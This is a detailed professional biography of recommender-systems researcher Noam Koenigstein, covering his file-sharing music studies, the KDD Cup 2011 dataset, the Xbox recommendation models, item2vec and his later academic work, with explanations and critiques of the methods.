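# Noam Koenigstein: a professional biography

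## Graduate research at Tel Aviv University: music, file sharing and ratings, 2007–2013

Noam Koenigstein is an Israeli machine-learning researcher who works on recommender systems, which predict which items a person will want and rank them, and on methods for explaining the output of neural networks. He joined Microsoft in 2011, where he worked on recommendations for the Xbox, and moved to the Israeli innovation lab of the bank Citi in 2017. Since 2018 he has taught at Tel Aviv University, where, according to the university's *Dr. Noam Koenigstein*, he directs the DELTA Lab ("DEep Learning Technologies and Applications").

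Koenigstein received a B.Sc. in computer science from the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, in 2007 and an M.Sc. in electrical engineering from Tel Aviv University in 2009. He completed his Ph.D. on machine-learning algorithms for recommender systems at the same university's School of Electrical Engineering in 2013, about two years after he moved to Microsoft. These dates come from his Tel Aviv University engineering faculty page, *פרופ' נעם קניגשטיין*.

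### Vectors for listeners and songs

Most of his early papers concern music. One idea behind them is collaborative filtering, which means recommending items based on the recorded behaviour of many users, without any description of the items. If people who like one song tend to like another, the software can recommend the second to a listener who likes the first, even if neither is labelled as jazz.

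A common way to do this is matrix factorization. The ratings form a table with a row for every user and a column for every song, but only a few cells are filled. The method gives each user and each song a short list of numbers, called a vector. It predicts how well a user and a song match by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their vectors and adding the results, which gives the inner product. If the listener's vector is (0.9, 0.2), the first song's is (0.8, 0.1) and the second song's is (0.1, 0.9), then the inner product is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for the first song and 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27 for the second, so the recommender ranks the first song higher.

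A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the inner products are close to the ratings users gave, and the same vectors then give predictions for the empty cells. Koren and Bell describe the numbers as factors inferred automatically from user feedback. One of them might track how danceable a song is, or something that has no name. A learned vector that lies near the vectors of similar items is called an embedding.

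Ratings are easier to interpret than implicit feedback, such as purchases or plays, because a low rating records dislike. Implicit feedback shows what a user chose but not what the user disliked. A listener who didn't play a song may have skipped it on purpose or never heard of it.

Koenigstein's later research also uses attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", an attribution method might give high scores to the pixels of the muzzle and low scores to those of the grass.

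### Looking for new artists in search queries

His first papers used an especially rough kind of implicit feedback. The page *Noam Koenigstein* in the computer-science bibliography dblp lists eight conference papers from 2008 to 2010, seven of them with Yuval Shavitt, a professor of electrical engineering at Tel Aviv. Much of their data came from Gnutella, a peer-to-peer network whose users searched one another's computers for files, mostly pirated music, and copied them directly. Each search was a short string of text, such as a singer's name, and the researchers had a system that intercepted these strings and identified where they came from.

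In *Spotting out emerging artists using geo-aware analysis of P2P query strings* (2008), Koenigstein, Shavitt and Tankel aimed to find promising artists before rival record labels did. They assumed that new artists, especially rappers, first gain fans in their home town, where they can perform and sell their music. On a map of search queries, such an artist appears as a spike over one city with almost nothing elsewhere. They call this pattern a delta function, after the mathematical object whose mass is all at a single point.

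A patent application by the same three inventors, Ramot at Tel Aviv University's *Method, a system and a computer program product for detecting a local phenomenon* (2009), describes a procedure based on this premise. The system counts identical query strings within each area to make a local popularity chart and across all areas to make a global one, then selects strings by their scores on both. In an invented example, a name ranked 20th in Atlanta and 5,000th nationally would be a candidate, while Beyoncé, who is popular everywhere, would not. Speed of growth also mattered. The university's press release, *Spotting the next great music superstar* (2008), describes artists whose weekly queries in their home area rose from 5 to 20 and then to 150.

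The study used nine months of data from 2007. According to the release, the team examined the first six months and then used the last three to follow what became of the artists. The success rate of about 30% is the share of artists on the algorithm's short list who went on to national success, according to the abstract of the later journal version, Koenigstein and Shavitt's *Talent scouting in P2P networks* (2012). It excludes artists who broke through without ever making the list, so a label cannot use it to estimate how many future stars the method would miss.

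Press accounts gave other numbers. Discover's *"Magic" Software Can Predict What CD You'll Be Buying* put the rate at 15 to 30%, and the press release gave up to 50% "in some cases". Meredith Price Levitt, in *The Jerusalem Post*, explained that the 50% applied to places such as Atlanta, where a local hip-hop hit has a better chance of spreading. She also reported that the team defined success in two ways, as becoming popular nationwide on Gnutella or as reaching the charts of *Billboard*, the American music-trade magazine. The second is surely harder, and Levitt does not say which definition the 30% refers to.

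The team's main example was Shop Boyz, an Atlanta group. According to Discover, the software identified them nine weeks before they signed a record deal and twelve weeks before "Party Like a Rockstar" peaked at number two. The 30% figure is better evidence than a single hit, which proves little. It sounds high in a business where most new artists fail, but a fair test would compare it with a human scout's picks from the same cities over the same months.

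### File sharing and the Billboard charts

In the next study, *Predicting Billboard Success Using Data-Mining in P2P Networks* (2009), Koenigstein, Shavitt and Zilberman set geography aside and examined whether searches for a song rise and fall with its commercial success. They listed their affiliation as the School of Electrical Engineering at Tel Aviv University. They used 185,598,176 queries from the United States. The paper gives the collection period as 23 weeks in one place and 30 in another; its dates, 7 January to 27 July 2007, fit the longer figure better.

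For each week, the authors ranked the query strings by how often they occurred. "Adult" came first every week, and the charts mixed song titles with artists' names and pornography, so Carrie Underwood's "Before He Cheats" was 17th on the Billboard Hot 100 in the second week of 2007 but 374th on the Gnutella chart. The authors therefore kept at least 2,000 strings a week. For each song, they calculated a correlation coefficient between its weekly positions on the two charts, which is 1 when the two series move exactly in step and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. They used only the weeks in which the song was on both charts, and only songs with at least four such weeks.

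| Comparison | Songs | Average correlation | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnutella and Hot 100, same week | 135 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gnutella and Digital Songs, same week | 113 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Gnutella and the next week's Hot 100 | 130 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Gnutella and the next week's Digital Songs | 108 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hot 100 and a different song on Gnutella | 52 | −0.006 | 0.023 |

The abstract reports the correlation as 0.88–0.89. Those are the medians against the following week's charts, and the averages are much lower because a minority of songs fitted badly. The last row controls for the tendency of songs on any chart to climb and then sink, which could have produced high correlations by itself. Pairing each song with a different one at random eliminated the correlation.

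None of this shows that downloading raises or lowers record sales. Radio play, which is itself part of the Hot 100 ranking, could send some listeners to Gnutella and others to a shop in the same week. The coefficient also ignores scale, so a song can score close to 1 even if it ranks far lower on one chart than on the other. Every song in the sample had already reached a Billboard chart, so the comparison leaves out songs that people searched for heavily but never bought.

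Billboard collects its data during the ten days before a chart appears, which makes the one-week lead less impressive. The authors conclude that downloads and sales moved together with little or no gap, and that the advantage of the Gnutella figures was simply that they were available a week sooner. The paper does contain some evidence for a longer lead, since 75% of the Hot 100 songs peaked on Gnutella before they peaked on Billboard, and the average gap was 2.39 weeks.

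Koenigstein and colleagues also tried to forecast a song's peak chart position, starting in the week it entered the chart. Using query counts alone, their forecasts for 200 songs missed the peak by 18 places on average. Predicting only whether a song would be a hit worked better. One rule learned from the data was that a song would reach the top 20 of the Hot 100 if it had ranked above 60th on the Gnutella chart, and this was right 82% of the time. Adding the song's first Billboard position raised the accuracy to 86%. The Billboard position alone gave less than 80%, so the search data improved accuracy by more than six percentage points.

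Koenigstein, Shavitt and colleagues (2010) examined the weaknesses of their own data in *On the Applicability of Peer-to-Peer Data in Music Information Retrieval Research*. They studied the effects of crawling only part of a network, the noise in the data, and the geography of songs and searches. Another 2010 paper, *Collaborative Filtering Based on P2P Networks*, written with Shavitt, Gert Lanckriet and Brian McFee, connected file sharing to what became the subject of Koenigstein's doctorate.

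### The Yahoo! Music ratings

Explicit ratings by identifiable accounts suited that subject far better than anonymous searches, and Yahoo! had collected such ratings from users of its music service for a decade. Koenigstein worked on them with Gideon Dror and Yehuda Koren. In February 2011, Music Machinery's *Is the KDD Cup really music recommendation?* (2011) introduced him as an organiser of that year's KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, and quoted him as saying he had worked with the dataset for six months. This role did not make him a Yahoo! employee; that August, a competing team's blog post, *Efficient multicore collaborative filtering* (2011), called him "a Tel-Aviv PhD candidate".

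Dror, Koenigstein and colleagues (2012), who organised the contest, report in *The Yahoo! Music Dataset and KDD-Cup'11* that it had 2,389 participants. The contest ran from 15 March to 30 June 2011 and had two tasks, each with its own sample of the data. In the first, contestants had to predict the ratings from 0 to 100 that users had given to musical items. In the second, they had to separate the songs a user loved from other songs.

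The dataset for the first task held 262,810,175 ratings by 1,000,990 users of 624,961 items, which covered only about 0.04% of the possible pairs of users and items. The data of the Netflix Prize, the best-known earlier contest of this kind, had about 100 million ratings of some 17,000 films by roughly 480,000 users, which covered more than 1%. Models therefore had much less data to learn from for a typical Yahoo! item. The organisers withheld each user's last six ratings as the test, so contestants had to predict later tastes from earlier ones. They scored predictions by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. One error of 40 points therefore counts as much as sixteen errors of 10.

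Some music researchers disliked the contest because Yahoo! had replaced the names of all songs, albums, artists and genres with numbers. Oscar Celma, who had written a book on music recommendation, objected that this left only an exercise in collaborative filtering on a huge dataset. Amélie Anglade pointed out that the anonymity excluded everyone who analysed sound, scores or lyrics. According to Music Machinery, Koenigstein answered that Yahoo!'s lawyers required it after recent lawsuits over released ratings. He added that even without names, music differed from other domains, for example in how popularity changes over time.

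Both sides were partly right. The data did contain information specific to music, as the model described below shows. But every item in the dataset had at least 20 ratings, so the contest could not test ways to recommend songs that nobody has rated, which is what a music service most needs for new releases. Koenigstein later used the data to test explanations of recommendations.

He presented his own model for the data at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, in October 2011. He is the first author, ahead of Dror and Koren, in the conference programme, ACM RecSys' *Session: Emerging Recommendation Domains*. The model is a matrix factorization with an elaborate set of biases. In its ordinary form the method predicts a rating as a sum:

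predicted rating = overall average + user bias + item bias + inner product of the two vectors

The user bias accounts for people who rate everything high, and the item bias accounts for songs that nearly everyone likes. If the average is 50, the user bias +10, the item bias +5 and the inner product −8, the predicted rating is 57. Koenigstein, Dror and Koren added bias terms for two things the ordinary form of the model leaves out.

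One was the hierarchy in the data, which linked each track to its album, artist and genres. Users of Yahoo! Music rated all four kinds of item. Twenty ratings give a poor estimate of a track's own bias, but its artist may have thousands, and a term shared by everything by that artist lets the track benefit from them. *Efficient multicore collaborative filtering*, which describes the entry that came fifth in the first task, presents a similar idea. Someone who likes Madonna will probably like Madonna songs they have not yet rated, so the entry gave artists their own vectors. Its independent development by two groups is a good sign for the idea, but the fifth-placed entry blended many algorithms, so its rank cannot show how much the artist vectors contributed.

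The other addition was time. Koren had already argued, in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, that a recommender should model both how tastes drift and how products go in and out of favour. The Yahoo! timestamps were precise enough to identify single sessions as well. In a sample of the data that Music Machinery printed, one user gave fourteen items a score of 90 within the same minute. Fourteen separate judgements are unlikely to agree so well, so a model that treats them as independent will learn too much from that user's mood or haste at that moment.

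Dror, Koenigstein and Koren returned to the model in *Web-scale media recommendation systems* (2012) as an example of how to design a recommender. They added one component at a time, each meant to capture one characteristic of the data, and advised using the same procedure for other recommendation problems. Koenigstein was at Microsoft by then.

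## Recommender systems at Microsoft, 2011–2017

At Microsoft, Koenigstein returned from explicit ratings to implicit feedback. *The Xbox recommender system* (Koenigstein, Nice and colleagues, 2012), presented at RecSys in Dublin, describes a recommender the company had recently added to Xbox Live Marketplace, the online shop on its games console. The system relied largely on implicit feedback and recommended films and games to tens of millions of users a day.

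*Beyond Collaborative Filtering* (2016), a later paper by Sar Shalom, Koenigstein and colleagues, describes the Xbox 360's recommendations at the end of 2014. The home screen had two recommended items in its upper right corner, one above the other. A button below them opened a second screen with a row of 20. A matrix factorization model trained on the purchases of tens of millions of users scored each item. Before each visit, simple rules used these scores to draw a fresh and varied selection.

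### Disliked or never considered

If a film was missing from an Xbox user's record, the user might have rejected it or never considered it, an ambiguity found in all implicit feedback. Koenigstein and Ulrich Paquet of Microsoft Research built a model that separates the two cases, which they described in *One-class Collaborative Filtering with Random Graphs* (Paquet and Koenigstein, 2013). The model replaced the earlier version of the Xbox recommender system and served more than 50 million users.

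It treats watching a film as the result of two steps. First the user considers the film, and then the user likes it or doesn't. The probability of both is a product:

P(watched) = P(considered) × σ(u · v + b)

Here u and v are the vectors of the user and the film, u · v is their inner product, and b is the sum of their biases. The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1.4 becomes about 80%.

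Suppose a user has an 80% chance of liking each of two films once they consider it. They have a 50% chance of considering the first, a blockbuster, and a 1% chance of considering the second, an obscure film. The user then has a 40% chance of watching the blockbuster and a 0.8% chance of watching the obscure film. If they have watched neither, there is a one in six chance that they considered the blockbuster and disliked it, but only about a one in 500 chance that they did so with the obscure film. Not watching a film is therefore some evidence of the user's taste if the film is a blockbuster, but almost none if it is obscure.

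In the conference abstract, Paquet and Koenigstein contrasted disliking an item with being unaware of it. After publication, in an annotated version that September, they changed being unaware of the item to not considering it. The second wording is better, since most people have heard of many films they never thought of watching.

### Training on random graphs

The model needed examples of films that users had considered and rejected. Without them, it would fit the data best by predicting that everyone likes everything. But the data contained no such examples, and Xbox had about a trillion possible user-item pairs, too many to estimate separately for each one whether the user had considered the item.

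Paquet and Koenigstein therefore drew the rejected films at random. For a user who had watched seven films, the program picked seven others and treated them as considered but not liked. Doing this for every user produces a random graph, a set of links between users and films that substitutes for the hidden record of what people considered. The graph has about twice as many links as the record of what they watched. The program picks popular films more often because Paquet and Koenigstein assumed that the hidden links are spread as unevenly as the visible ones. A further setting reduces the rejections of popular films, in case they are popular because they are better.

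Training then runs in rounds:

1. The program draws a new random graph.
2. It holds the films' vectors fixed and updates those of all users. No user's update depends on another's, so many processors can share the work.
3. It holds the users' vectors fixed and updates those of all films in the same way.
4. It blends the new estimates with the old ones, after the first rounds giving the new ones less than full weight.

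A film wrongly treated as rejected in one round will probably not be drawn for the same user in the next, so such errors tend to average out. The sample of Xbox data in the paper had 6.2 million users, 12,000 films and 44 million viewings, which makes about 74 billion possible user-film pairs. One random graph has about 88 million links, roughly 850 times fewer. The films can also be divided among several machines, which then exchange only short summaries of what their data imply about each user.

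The method is Bayesian, so each number in a vector has a mean and a spread that measures its uncertainty. A wide spread pulls the predicted probability that a user will like a film towards 50%. Most predictions for users who had watched only one film were close to 50%, and predictions became more confident as users watched more films.

Drawing one rejected film for each watched one amounts to assuming that people like about half of the films they consider. The viewing data do not establish that share. If the program drew three rejected films for each watched one, the predicted probabilities would fall, so they are more useful for comparing films than as literal chances that someone will like one.

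### Results against the compared methods

To test the model, Paquet and Koenigstein removed one film from each user's record and trained on the rest. Once users had watched ten to twenty films, the model wrongly predicted dislike of the missing film in 16–19% of cases, given that the user had considered it. They compare this with the typical error in systems based on explicit ratings, about 20% of the rating scale (for example, about 20 points out of 100 on the Yahoo! Music data).

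This comparison is weak. Users had watched every film in the test, so a model that predicted "like" for everything would have made no errors. A proper test would also need films that users had considered and rejected, which the data lack. According to the paper, their absence prevented a direct check of whether the probabilities were accurate.

The ranking test is more informative. For each user, a method ranks all the films not in the training record, and its score is the share ranked below the removed film. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking the removed film first gives 1. The baseline was Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns to rank films a user has watched above those the user has not. The authors trained it once with unwatched films drawn uniformly and once with popular ones drawn more often. They ran the test on the Xbox sample and on the Netflix Prize data, where they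 counted ratings of four or five stars as likes.

The uniform version of BPR did best when results were averaged over users. The authors expected this, since that version directly optimizes the score they used. Their own model also did well by this measure when they multiplied the probability of liking a film by its popularity. But both methods did well because of popular films and did poorly on the rest. For less familiar films, the probability of liking alone gave the best ranking, with the popularity-weighted version of BPR just behind. The pattern was the same on both datasets.

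The model's advantage was thus more in flexibility than in accuracy. BPR needed two separately trained models to cover popular and obscure films, whereas the Xbox model kept popularity and taste separate, so the company could decide how much weight to give each. This is useful to a shop because customers can find the blockbusters without help. Finding the right balance would require experiments with live users, which the paper does not include.

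Paquet and Koenigstein write that in practice they also used descriptive data about items, so that films with common features could share information, which helps with new releases. In October 2013 they presented *Xbox movies recommendations*, which describes a matrix factorization that selects the film labels that help with prediction and discards the others. Microsoft also bought descriptions from Jinni, a company whose "Entertainment Genome" describes the films and shows in the Xbox catalogue, under a multi-year agreement that Roseveare (2013) reported in *Xbox selects Jinni for video discovery*.

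### Finding the best items faster

When a user switches on the console, the recommender still has to find the items whose vectors have the highest inner products with the user's vector. The obvious way is to score every item and sort the results. Scoring the 624,961 items in the Yahoo! Music data with vectors of 20 numbers takes about 12.5 million multiplications per request.

Computer scientists have long had data structures that find the nearest point to a given one without checking every point. But these structures work with distances, and the nearest item may not have the highest inner product. Take a user x = (1, 1) and two items, a = (3, 0) and b = (1, 1). The inner products are 3 for a and 2 for b, so the recommender should choose a. A nearest-point search would return b, because b is the same point as x, while the squared distance from x to a is 5.

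Bachrach, Finkelstein and colleagues, in *Speeding Up the Xbox Recommender System Using a Euclidean Transformation for Inner-Product Spaces*, a RecSys paper of 2014 with Koenigstein among its seven authors, removed this obstacle by adding one number to each vector. Let φ be the length of the longest item vector. Then

- an item y becomes (√(φ² − |y|²), y), where |y| is the length of y;
- a user x becomes (0, x).

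In the example φ is 3, so a becomes (0, 3, 0), b becomes (√7, 1, 1) and x becomes (0, 1, 1). The squared distance from x is now 5 for a and 7 for b, so a is correctly the nearer item.

This always works, because the extra number gives every item the same length, φ. The squared distance between a user and an item then comes to

|x|² + φ² − 2(x · y).

For a given user, the first two terms are the same for all items, so a higher inner product means a shorter distance. Ranking items by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by inner product.

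The search itself is approximate. The authors compared several data structures and chose a PCA tree, named after principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The tree divides the items in half along the first of these directions, divides each half along the second, and so on. Ten levels would split the Yahoo! catalogue into 1,024 groups of about 610 items each. The program follows the user's vector down the tree to one group and scores only the items in it.

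An item just across one of the dividing lines could be the best match. To catch these, Bachrach and colleagues also search every group reached by changing exactly one decision on the way down. With ten levels this adds ten groups, so the program scores about 6,700 items instead of 624,961. They tested the method on Xbox films and Yahoo! Music, and reported significantly shorter retrieval times with slightly worse recommendations. The loss comes entirely from the groups the program skips, since the change of vectors preserves the ranking.

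### Who developed the Xbox algorithm

According to his biography at Tel Aviv University, Koenigstein "developed the algorithm for Xbox recommendations serving millions of users worldwide". The same words appear in the speaker's note for his 2017 talk, so the two sources are not independent. The papers show that more people were involved.

Koenigstein is the first author of the 2012 paper describing the system, with Nir Nice, Paquet and Nir Schleyen. Paquet is the first of two authors on the 2013 paper about the model that replaced it, and its acknowledgements name Nice, Shahar Keren and Shimon Shlevich for their input, management and engineering. The 2014 paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order does not indicate their contributions. The dblp bibliography also lists Koenigstein and Paquet among the seven authors of a 2014 study of how groups watch television.

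Other people at Microsoft were working on the same problem when Koenigstein arrived. In a talk recorded in December 2011, *Collaborative Learning of Preferences for Recommending Games and Media* (Graepel, 2012), Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, described recent work on a recommender for games, videos and music on Xbox Live Marketplace, which then had more than 35 million users. He had done the work with Paquet and Tim Salimans. The three published a related model in *Collaborative Learning of Preference Rankings* (Salimans, Paquet and Graepel, 2012). The model learns from statements that a user prefers one item to another, and they tested it on a well-known dataset of people's preferences among kinds of sushi.

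Graepel's model drew in turn on two earlier Microsoft systems. TrueSkill estimates the skill of Xbox players from their game results. *Matchbox*, published by Stern, Herbrich and Graepel in 2009, represented users and items as vectors and compared them by inner products, using descriptions of both as well as past behaviour.

The 2013 paper contains the best evidence of what was inherited and what was new. Paquet and Koenigstein write that fitting their model would follow known methods if it weren't for the hidden graph, and they cite *Matchbox* and an earlier paper by Paquet for those methods. The general Bayesian methods therefore came from Paquet and the Cambridge group. The hidden graph was new, and the way of sampling it resembles a technique used by leading entries in the 2011 KDD Cup, which Koenigstein helped to organise. He may well have brought that idea with him, but a jointly written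 paper can't show which author contributed it.

It is fair to say that Koenigstein "developed" the algorithm if this means he was one of the main people who built it, but he did not invent it alone. Paquet, who is named on Graepel's project and on all the Xbox papers described here, has at least as good a claim to credit for it.

### The Microsoft Store team and the choice of a whole list

From 2014 Koenigstein managed the research team for recommendations in Microsoft's Store, according to the 2017 speaker's note. In this period he worked with Oren Barkan on item2vec, a way to learn embeddings of items, and on a poster about explaining recommendations. He also studied which items to show together, a problem that better predictions of taste could not solve.

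Oren Sar Shalom, Hastagiri Vanchinathan, Koenigstein and Paquet treated the prediction of ratings as a "solved" problem. Sar Shalom and Vanchinathan did the work while at Microsoft's research and development centre in Israel. The four studied one month of records from late 2014, with samples of 5.3 million displays of the two-item list and 6.3 million displays of the 20-item list, each shown to about 1.4 million users.

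In the two-item list, users clicked on the upper item more often when its predicted rating was higher, and its similarity to the lower item made little difference. When the lower item had a high predicted rating, users clicked on it more often if it resembled the upper item, but when its predicted rating was low, a contrasting item did better. The authors' explanation is that people look at the upper item first, and that a similar second item works well when a user's taste can be predicted confidently, while a different one is a hedge when it can't.

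Repetition also had a more complicated effect than expected. Users eventually tire of an item they see repeatedly, but in the records, clicks seemed to become most likely only after an item had been displayed a number of times. Click rates also varied with the time of day. The paper divided the day into six four-hour periods, and in the strongest of them 27% of users had a click rate at least 30% above their average.

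To use these patterns, Koenigstein and his co-authors added a second model on top of the existing recommender. Matrix factorization still predicts what a user will like. The second model combines those predictions with facts such as how often the user has already seen an item, and estimates the probability that the user will click on anything in the list. It consists of 98 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

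Sar Shalom and colleagues estimated that this would raise the click rate by a factor of up to 3 on the home screen and up to 2.7 on the recommendations screen. They based these figures on past records, giving more weight to clicks on lists that the old system had rarely shown. That is a reasonable way to judge a new policy before trying it, but less reliable than a live experiment. The factor of 3 also applies to a list that people mostly ignored, where the click rate was already very low.

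Koenigstein turned these concerns into a general criticism of his field at RecSys in 2017. In the abstract of his talk, *Rethinking Collaborative Filtering* (Koenigstein, 2017), he observed that ten years after the Netflix Prize, most leading models were still designed to predict users' future actions from their past ones. His main argument was that most of these models do not match the true objective of systems in industry.

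He made his case through a series of questions, including how predicting a user's actions differs from improving a company's business metrics. Someone who buys a football game every year will probably buy the next edition, so a recommender that suggests it makes a correct prediction but may not add a sale. The 2013 ranking test had this weakness because it rewarded methods for recovering a film that the user had found anyway.

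He also asked whether accuracy and diversity really conflict, as researchers often assumed. The Xbox records had already partly answered this by showing that the better choice depended on the item's position and on how certain the system's estimate of the user's taste was. His other questions were which measurements are worth making before a live experiment, and whether learning from historical data was still relevant given contextual bandits. These programs choose what to show, record the response and adjust, sometimes showing an uncertain item to learn more.

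The 2016 estimates are the strongest support for his thesis in his published work, since they suggest that a system that predicts taste well could still be missing most of its possible clicks. They do not support abandoning collaborative filtering, because the second layer took its main inputs from an ordinary matrix factorization, which he and his co-authors still considered very effective at learning what people like.

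## Work with Oren Barkan and the return to the university, 2016–2022

While Koenigstein was running the Store team, he began publishing with Oren Barkan, who became his most frequent co-author. Barkan is now an assistant professor of computer science at the Open University of Israel, where he heads the AI research group. The bibliography site dblp lists earlier papers by Barkan on identifying speakers by their voices, face recognition and low-dose CT scans. He completed a doctorate at Tel Aviv University in 2018, two years after his first papers with Koenigstein.

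As of 20 April 2025, dblp listed 43 published works by Koenigstein and Barkan together, excluding 23 preprint entries, nearly all of them earlier versions of the same papers. Three of the 43 date from 2016, and two of those are versions of one paper on item2vec. Barkan co-wrote 36 of the 37 papers dblp lists for Koenigstein from 2020 onwards. The true share is somewhat lower, because dblp covers computer science and misses Koenigstein's papers on storing fruit, which he wrote with other people. The Open University of Israel lists four more joint papers, dated November 2025 to March 2026.

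### item2vec: products as words

Unlike the Xbox recommender, which gave every user a vector, *Item2Vec* (Barkan and Koenigstein, 2016) learned vectors only for items. The method was intended for lists such as "People also like" in the Windows 10 app store, which shows apps similar to the one a customer is looking at. Someone reading about an app has already shown an interest, so people often click on these lists more than on general recommendations. Learning vectors only for items also suits the many shops that have no record of who placed an order. A music service may have hundreds of millions of users but only tens of thousands of artists, so modeling the artists alone takes much less computation.

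The method comes from word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Word2vec learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. "Tea" and "coffee" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so they get similar vectors. Barkan and Koenigstein treated an order as a sentence and each product in it as a word. They ignored the sequence in which customers chose the products, so any two products in the same order counted as neighbours.

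Each item i has two vectors, u_i for when it is the item under consideration and v_i for when it is a neighbour of another item. For a set of K items, training maximizes

(1/K) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} log p(j | i)

where p(j | i) measures how well item i predicts item j. Calculating this as an exact probability would mean comparing item i with the whole catalogue at every step. The technique called skip-gram with negative sampling uses a cheaper substitute:

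p(j | i) = σ(u_i · v_j) × ∏ₙ σ(−u_i · v_n)

As in the Xbox model, σ turns any number into a probability. The items n are negative examples, which the program draws at random and treats as not belonging with i, much as Koenigstein and Paquet had done with films in that model.

For example, an order containing a tablet, a keyboard and a case gives six training pairs, because each item is used to predict the other two. In one pair, the keyboard is used to predict the case. If a football game is the only negative example, and the keyboard's inner products with the case and the game both start at 0.5, the expression equals σ(0.5) × σ(−0.5), or about 0.24. Training raises the inner product with the case and lowers the one with the game. Once they reach 2 and −2, the expression is about 0.78.

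Two competing tablet cases may never appear in the same order, because a customer needs only one. But if customers buy each case with the tablet, training moves both cases' u vectors towards the tablet's v vector, so the two u vectors end up close together. Barkan and Koenigstein measured the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their u vectors, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

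Popular items would dominate this training, so the program randomly leaves them out of many sets. With the settings for the music data, it drops about 90% of the entries for an artist who makes up one in a thousand entries. It also draws negative examples in proportion to their popularity raised to the power 3/4, so an item 10,000 times as popular as another is only 1,000 times as likely to be a negative example.

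### The comparison with singular value decomposition

Barkan and Koenigstein used two private Microsoft datasets. The first had 9 million entries recording which artists users had played on Xbox Music, covering 732,000 users and 49,000 artists. The second had 379,000 Microsoft Store orders, covering 1,706 products, with no information about the customers.

The authors compared their method with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to summarize a large table by its strongest patterns. They counted how often each pair of items occurred together, scaled the counts to allow for popularity, and used SVD to reduce each item's row to a short vector. They then checked whether a majority vote among an artist's eight nearest neighbours gave the artist's genre.

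| Artists tested | SVD | item2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 most popular | 85% | 86.4% |
| 10,000 most popular | 80.2% | 82% |
| 20,000 most popular | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| 10,000 unpopular (fewer than 15 listeners each) | 58.4% | 68% |

The methods were nearly equal for well-known artists, but item2vec was almost ten percentage points better for obscure ones. Barkan and Koenigstein attribute this to the way it limits the influence of popular items. Some of the genre labels, which they took from the web, were wrong. The rapper DMX, for example, was labelled R&B and soul, while item2vec placed him among hip-hop artists. Such errors lower a method's measured accuracy even when its classification is correct, but they also suggest that item2vec could be used to find mislabelled items.

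Genre is only a rough measure of how good a recommendation is, and the authors reported no clicks or sales. In the Store lists they printed, item2vec's suggestions are clearly better. For Windows Server 2012, it suggested licences for other server software, while SVD suggested toy building sets and a basketball game. The music lists are harder to judge because a fan might prefer either method's suggestions. For Justin Timberlake, item2vec suggested Rihanna and Beyoncé, while SVD suggested NSYNC, his former band.

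The two methods are also similar. Although *Item2Vec* contrasts a neural embedding with a matrix method, *Co-Factorization Model for Collaborative Filtering with Session-based Data* (2021) describes item2vec as an implicit factorization of a table too. Each cell in that table measures how much more often two items occur together than chance would predict. Part of item2vec's advantage may therefore come from how it weights the counts, and an SVD with different scaling might have narrowed the gap. Barkan and Koenigstein tested only one version of SVD and left more complex methods for later. Their abstract fairly describes item2vec as "competitive with SVD".

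Item2vec cannot give a useful vector to a product that nobody has bought yet, because the product appears in no orders. Judging by the titles in the dblp list, Barkan and Koenigstein worked on this problem for several years. They posted *The Deep Journey from Content to Collaborative Filtering* with Eylon Yogev in 2016, published a model for "completely cold" items with Yogev and Ori Katz in 2019, and followed it with a hierarchical version of item2vec in 2020.

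### Citi, Tel Aviv University and the DELTA Lab

In 2017 Koenigstein became head of data science at Citi's Israeli Innovation Lab, with the title of senior vice president, and stayed about a year. He joined the Department of Industrial Engineering at Tel Aviv University in 2018, and dblp lists no publications by him for that year. A 2021 paper gives his affiliation as "Microsoft & Tel Aviv University", so he had either returned to Microsoft or kept a position there. His university biographies mention only his earlier period at Microsoft.

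Tel Aviv University's web pages give his rank differently. The DELTA Lab website and the data science centre's page list him as "Dr." and his 2018 post as "Senior Lecturer (Assistant Professor)". The engineering faculty's page lists him as "Prof." and the same post as "Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor)". Senior lecturer is normally the Israeli equivalent of assistant professor, so the faculty page probably combines his starting rank with a later promotion. In August 2026, the most recent listing, the university's *Academic Staff*, gave his title as "Prof.", which Israeli universities use for both associate and full professors. By then his department had become the School of Industrial & Intelligent Systems Engineering.

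At the DELTA Lab, Koenigstein and his students apply deep learning to practical problems. They work on inflation forecasting with the Bank of Israel, and several students have written theses on estimating or predicting consumer prices. With the Volcani Institute, an agricultural research organisation, they study how breaks in cold storage affect oranges and grapes. They also work on sound matching, which means finding the settings that make a synthesizer reproduce a given sound, a task audio experts otherwise do by hand. Barkan and David Tsiris had worked on sound matching together before Koenigstein joined them for a 2019 paper. Recommender systems remain a core subject, alongside explainable AI (XAI), which studies how to show people why a model produced a given output.

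### Explaining a recommendation by its tags

Koenigstein's work on explaining recommendations began at Microsoft with a 2014 RecSys poster, *A Hybrid Explanations Framework for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ben-Elazar and Koenigstein, 2014). The poster addressed a weakness of the Xbox recommender, which used matrix factorization. A simple system that matches similar items can show a customer that it suggested *Shrek* because they watched *Toy Story*. Matrix factorization fits all the user and item vectors together, so a suggestion cannot be clearly traced to one earlier film.

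They solved this by writing the reason separately, using tags that describe each game or film. The program gives each item in the user's history a weight, based for example on how often the user played it. To score a tag, it multiplies each item's weight by the tag's strength in that item and adds the results. It then adjusts the score for how well the tag serves as an explanation and how relevant it is to the recommended item. Suppose a user's history consists of a stealth game with weight 0.8 and a racing game with weight 0.2. If each game has its own tag at full strength, "stealth" scores 0.8 and "racing" 0.2 before adjustment. The program puts the top tags into a sentence template. In one Xbox One example, the resulting sentence mentioned the user's history of playing first-person stealth-action games.

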